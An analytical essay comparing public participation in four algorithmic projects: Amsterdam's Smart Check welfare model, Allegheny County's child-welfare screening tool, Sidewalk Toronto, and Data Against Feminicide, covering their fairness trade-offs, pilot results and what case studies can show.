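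The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people while catching more welfare applications with serious errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

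City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, and could only advise. It was still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it told the city to stop.

Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, lists three objections. The council thought that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that using so much personal data was disproportionate. It also worried that the city was running algorithms on residents' data without democratic control.

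The second objection was based on the council's figure that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a city that scores 1,600 applications examines about 1,550 honest ones to find 48 that are fraudulent. But Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt when the city reclaims the money, so counting only fraud understates what the city hoped to gain.

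The team removed age and some other variables and carried on. The council had therefore changed the model's inputs but not the decision to build it, which it cared about most. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right, but rejecting every version of the tool would still have been advice.

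### Choosing which errors to equalise

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the results by nationality from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, converted to numbers per 1,000 people.

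| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

The third row makes the model look unfair to Dutch applicants, while the other three make it look unfair to everyone else. When the true rate of problems differs between two groups, narrowing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but benefit recipients could have had useful views on the choice. The council had stopped taking part by the time the test results arrived in May 2022.

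To narrow the gap, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and afterwards the difference nearly disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the team had not checked for it.

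The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The pilot and the cancellation

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot led to more investigations, although the aim was to reduce them, and an investigation was barely more likely than before to find a problem. The bias also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

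The training data plausibly explains the extra investigations. More than half of its cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on it would probably flag too many. The city could have corrected this by raising the score needed for an investigation. Nobody has found as simple an explanation for the reversed bias.

The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about performance. Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals behind its analysis, which makes its version easier to check, although city staff ran its tests on the real data. Lighthouse Reports also says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during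 the pilot, so nobody could compare the model and the caseworkers on the same applications.

De Koning and others wanted about another year to refine the model. In late November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project and later said its bias would have been very hard to justify. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended ending it. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

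According to Openresearch.amsterdam, residents played a crucial role in the project. They clearly influenced the variables. Their part in the cancellation is less certain, because the alderman acted after the pilot and cited its results. The council's letter may have made it politically harder to continue with a biased model, but the record doesn't show this.

The elected city council had even less chance to influence the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, said the council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, and that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. By then the city had completed several assessments, including the Dutch human-rights assessment. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists that assessment and gives the model's current status as "out of use".

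Two months after the cancellation, the city abolished the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that found the council system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It planned a new system and promised to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients in the meantime. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, so it would be unfair to call it a punishment, but the people who had objected no longer had an official body through which to ask what came next.

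Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, offers the best defence of the model, which is that cancelling it returned the city to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. When the Pulitzer Center published the investigation in June 2025, the city had postponed its promised report on that bias several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and added that the council had always said so. But she and other advocates wanted the city to work instead on the cost of living, the paperwork and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested a different model that would find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

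### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff who answer calls about child neglect decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has helped them by scoring each report from 1 to 20. The current version estimates the risk that a court will remove a child from the home within two years. For most of the highest-scoring reports, staff need a supervisor's approval if they decide not to investigate.

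Allegheny County had good reason to want help deciding which cases to investigate. According to its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff had been screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Staff had access to records from many agencies but no standard way to weigh them.

The project began in 2014 with a request for proposals that already asked for predictive analytics. The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes six meetings. Three early meetings gathered feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". The county then held three that were open to the community, inviting more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results.

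The county says in its answer that feedback influenced the project throughout, but it doesn't name any resulting change or mention parents who had been investigated. It lists development costs of $1,185,424, made up of four contracts for design, technology and evaluation. About a third of the money went to evaluation, a generous share for a public software project, but none of the contracts was for involving families.

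The biggest early change was to score families when someone calls to report a concern, instead of scoring every child at birth. The project settled on this after discussion and preliminary work, but the county's documents don't make clear who argued for it. Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a specialist in child and family studies, considered the change ethically important in their review, which appears in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). A call gives the county some reason to look at a family's records without consent, and scoring only after a call means searching far fewer families' records.

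Dare and Gambrill argued that the county should compare the tool with existing practice, because staff without a model also make mistakes and stigmatise families. They accepted that the data reflected racial disparities, but thought these mattered less than in policing because a high score leads to further inquiry and help instead of punishment. They recommended training staff and restricting who could see the scores.

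Much of their case depends on how an investigation feels to a family. A parent may see an inspector at the door as the first step towards losing a child, even if the county means to be supportive. Two academics could identify this issue, but parents who had been through an investigation were better placed to judge it.

For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that predictive tools would repeat or worsen existing problems. They proposed using data to support families, and also suggested options that needed little or no technology. These proposals would have been useful in 2014, but by 2022 the county had been using its predictive tool for years, and the researchers had no authority to change it.

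### Did the tool widen racial disparities?

The evidence involves two separate comparisons, one between the tool and its users, and one between the periods before and after the tool was introduced.

In the first comparison, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Staff, who could overrule the scores, reduced the gap to 9%. Findings like this contributed to criticism of the tool, and Kawakami and colleagues note that critics also accused it of bias against disabled people.

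Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) made the second comparison in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, using about 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county began using the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap was about 3 points smaller overall, and it fell from about 6 points to 3 for reports with the same risk score. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months roughly halved.

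Both sets of findings can be true. Staff using the algorithm could produce a smaller gap than the algorithm would alone, and also a smaller gap than staff produced without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the algorithm alone purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. But it still shows how much the gap depends on staff feeling free to disagree with a score.

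The 2026 results deserve some caution. Two of the three researchers built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. They disclose all this, and their before-and-after method is sensible, but another team should repeat the work. The method also assumes that the gap would otherwise have followed the same trend. For removals, they could check this assumption against abuse reports, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score, and they got similar results.

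A smaller gap can also be good or bad for families. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that disparities in opened cases fell because the county opened more cases for white children. This is an improvement if those children needed help, but if they didn't, the county was only spreading needless intervention more evenly. Rittenhouse and colleagues offer some reassurance, finding that the share of screened-out reports in which a child was removed within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children.

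Removal is an imperfect measure of need, however, because the child welfare system helps cause it. The county replies that the outcome is reasonably independent because a judge decides and parents have lawyers. But if investigators and courts treat poor families more harshly, the predictions of a model trained on removals will partly reflect that treatment.

The evaluations also differ on consistency. The 2019 evaluation looked at 11 screeners who had handled many calls before and after the tool was introduced, and found no sign that it made screening more consistent. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 screeners and found that the racial gaps in their decisions varied less from screener to screener afterwards. Their study covers more screeners but only one kind of consistency.

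The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still presents the tool as in use and advises other places that are considering one. However, Oregon stopped using its own algorithm after concerns about Black families, and California dropped its plans for one partly for similar reasons. The ACLU audited Allegheny's tool, and its *The Devil is in the Details* treats the tool's design choices as policy decisions. That description fits well, because Rittenhouse and colleagues found that most of the change in disparities came from reports near and above the cut-off for near-automatic investigation. People at a public meeting could have discussed that cut-off without understanding the statistics.

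### Sidewalk Toronto

In March 2017 Waterfront Toronto, an agency of the federal, provincial and city governments, sought an "innovation and funding partner" for Quayside, a 12-acre lakeside site. In October it chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, which planned a neighbourhood with sensors, new building methods and self-driving vehicles. Public consultation began the next month.

Sidewalk Labs consulted residents extensively on its plan for Toronto's waterfront. It ran public roundtables, a residents' panel and an open workshop, and said it had heard from more than 21,000 people. But residents were discussing the company's vision after Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge, had already chosen the company as developer, and they could only advise. The agency's board and the governments behind it had the power to decide on the final plan.

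Data soon became the main subject of dispute. In October 2018 Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent trust to control data collected in public places. Ann Cavoukian, a former provincial privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned that month because Sidewalk Labs wouldn't require other companies to remove people's identities from data as they collected it. In February 2019 the Toronto Star reported that the company also hoped to develop a much larger area and receive a share of the resulting taxes. Residents started the #BlockSidewalk campaign, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued the three governments and Waterfront Toronto over privacy.

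In June 2019 Sidewalk Labs published a plan of more than 1,500 pages that covered 190 acres. Four months later, Waterfront Toronto got the company to limit the project to the original 12 acres, abandon the data trust and leave control of data to existing laws and public bodies. These large changes followed public opposition, but the agency's leaders also had their own objections, so the changes can't be credited to the public alone.

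The company withdrew on 7 May 2020, before the board's final vote. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said that economic uncertainty had made the 12-acre project too hard to finance without giving up core parts of the plan. This explanation is credible, because the pandemic had just made Toronto's property market uncertain, but it was also convenient for the company because it didn't blame the plan or the opposition.

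Opposition probably contributed indirectly to Sidewalk Labs' decision to leave. It helped keep the project to 12 acres, where the company had less room to recover its costs, and the delays meant that nothing was final when the pandemic began. Nobody can tell whether the company would have stayed in a better economy, or whether it would have left a popular 190-acre project in the same month.

In its defence, Waterfront Toronto fairly points out that it approved nothing before the public had seen the plan, and that its process reduced the company's demands. But if residents had been involved before the 2017 competition, they could have discussed whether the site needed a technology company at all. When the agency looked for new partners in 2021, it put more emphasis on affordable housing, and in 2022 it chose two property developers.

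### Data Against Feminicide

Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Official counts are often missing or incomplete, so activists across the Americas build their own records from news reports. The work is slow, and reading about killings every day is distressing.

Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT, open data specialist Silvana Fumega, and Helena Suárez Val, who keeps such a record for Uruguay, started Data Against Feminicide to support these groups. The researchers asked activists how they worked before deciding what to build. They settled on the modest task of finding news stories that may describe a feminicide, leaving people to decide which cases belong in the record. The activists kept control of their own databases.

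The project produced two tools. One searches the news, uses a model to estimate whether each story is about a feminicide, groups stories about the same case and sends them by email. The other is a browser extension that highlights names, places and other details in an article.

Harini Suresh, Rajiv Movva and colleagues describe the models in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022). Activists and researchers collected and labelled articles together, which meant discussing who counts as a victim of feminicide. Early models worked less well for groups that record killings of particular women, such as Indigenous women or Black women killed by police, because most of the training stories were about other cases. The team built new datasets and models for those groups. It tested the models on labelled articles, read through the mistakes and asked activists whether the results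 were relevant to their work.

A standard accuracy score could easily have hidden the problem. Suppose 90 of 100 relevant stories are of the common kind, and the model finds 85 of them but only two of the other ten. It has found 87% of the relevant stories, but it is nearly useless to the group that records those ten.

Published accounts focus more on the tools' design and pilots than on how many groups kept using them, so it is hard to judge how well the tools lasted. The researchers acknowledge a tension in using technology against a problem with deep social causes. The tools also depend on the press, so a killing that no newspaper covers will never appear in an alert.

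### The four projects compared

| Project | When people entered | What they could decide | What changed because of them | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | About two years into design | Nothing, though the city asked for their advice | The team removed age and other variables | The city cancelled it after a pilot, then abolished the council |
| Allegheny's tool | After the county had asked for predictive analytics | Nothing; groups could comment | The county reports influence but gives no clear example | Still in use, with disputed effects |
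| Sidewalk Toronto | After the agency had chosen a developer | Nothing formally, though opponents could campaign and sue | Pressure helped to shrink the site and end the data trust | The company withdrew, citing the economy |
| Data Against Feminicide | Before the team had settled the task | What to record, and much of the labelling | The task, the labels and separate models for some groups | Groups piloted the tools; long-term use is unclear |

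Data Against Feminicide is the only one of the four projects in which participants were involved early, and the only one in which the people consulted were the tool's users and shared its purpose. A claimant and a fraud investigator, by contrast, want different things from the same system. The project's more favorable results therefore can't be attributed to early involvement alone.

### What four cases can and cannot show

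Cases are good evidence of how involvement has an effect or loses it. In Amsterdam, the advisory council wrote a letter objecting to age as a variable and asking the city to stop the project. The team removed the variable, but the city didn't stop. This shows how an advisory body can change a system's details without changing its purpose. In Toronto, pressure from outside the official consultation seems to have achieved more than the roundtables did.

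These four projects can't show how often such outcomes occur or how large the average effect of involvement is. None has a closely matched project that went ahead without the public. Michigan's fraud system seems like a match for Smart Check, but it operated under different law, used different software and dates from a different decade. Amsterdam also tested its model before relying on it, and that testing might have revealed the bias even if no claimant had been consulted.

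These four projects are also a very small sample, and they weren't chosen at random. Even if they had been, and three of the four had gone well, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. It is also hard to decide which projects went well. Smart Check's cancellation was a success for people who feared discrimination but a failure for those who hoped to replace biased caseworkers.

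*Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) says there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. It warns that findings may look ad hoc and fragmented without a shared framework, partly because each project involves people in its own way. Asking the same four questions of every project would help a little, but only if organisations publish the answers.

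At present, the organisations that publish the most can look the worst. Amsterdam gave journalists its code, ran their tests on its own data and measured its caseworkers' bias, so its failures are unusually well documented. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.
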